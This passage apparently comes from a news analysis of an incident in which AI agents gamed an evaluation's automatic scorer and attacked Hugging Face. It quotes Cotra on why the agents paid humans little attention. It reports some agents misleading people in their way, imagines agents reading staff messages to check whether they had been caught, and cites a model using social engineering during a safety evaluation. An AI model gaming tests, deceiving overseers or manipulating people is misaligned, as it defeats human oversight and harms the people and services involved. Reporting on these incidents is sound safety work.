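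Cotra says that the agents "barely even thought about humans". She finds this one of the more comforting features of the incident, since they also made little effort to deceive the people overseeing them. She thinks the inattention is plausibly a fragile product of the situation rather than a lasting trait. She argues that the same models have a sophisticated understanding of people, since they also work as chatbots that give advice about users' mothers. That is true of GPT-5.6 Sol, but less certain for the research model, which OpenAI didn't intend to release.

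Cotra's explanation is that the agents took their idea of the evaluation from a published paper, which led them to expect an automatic scorer. If the paper had said that people check for cheating, as METR's own staff do, she thinks the agents would probably have put the same effort into fooling people. A few agents did mislead people who were directly in their way. Cotra imagines a similar group reading staff messages to find out whether anyone had noticed it. Its reasoning would then mention people constantly, because they would have become an obstacle to its goal.

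Other tests may already have produced this kind of attention. Patel mentions that Claude Mythos was willing to use social engineering when the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated it. An agent that manipulates someone has to pay attention to that person, if only as a means to its goal. Judged by how often it refers to people, such an agent would seem far more considerate than the ones that attacked Hugging Face.
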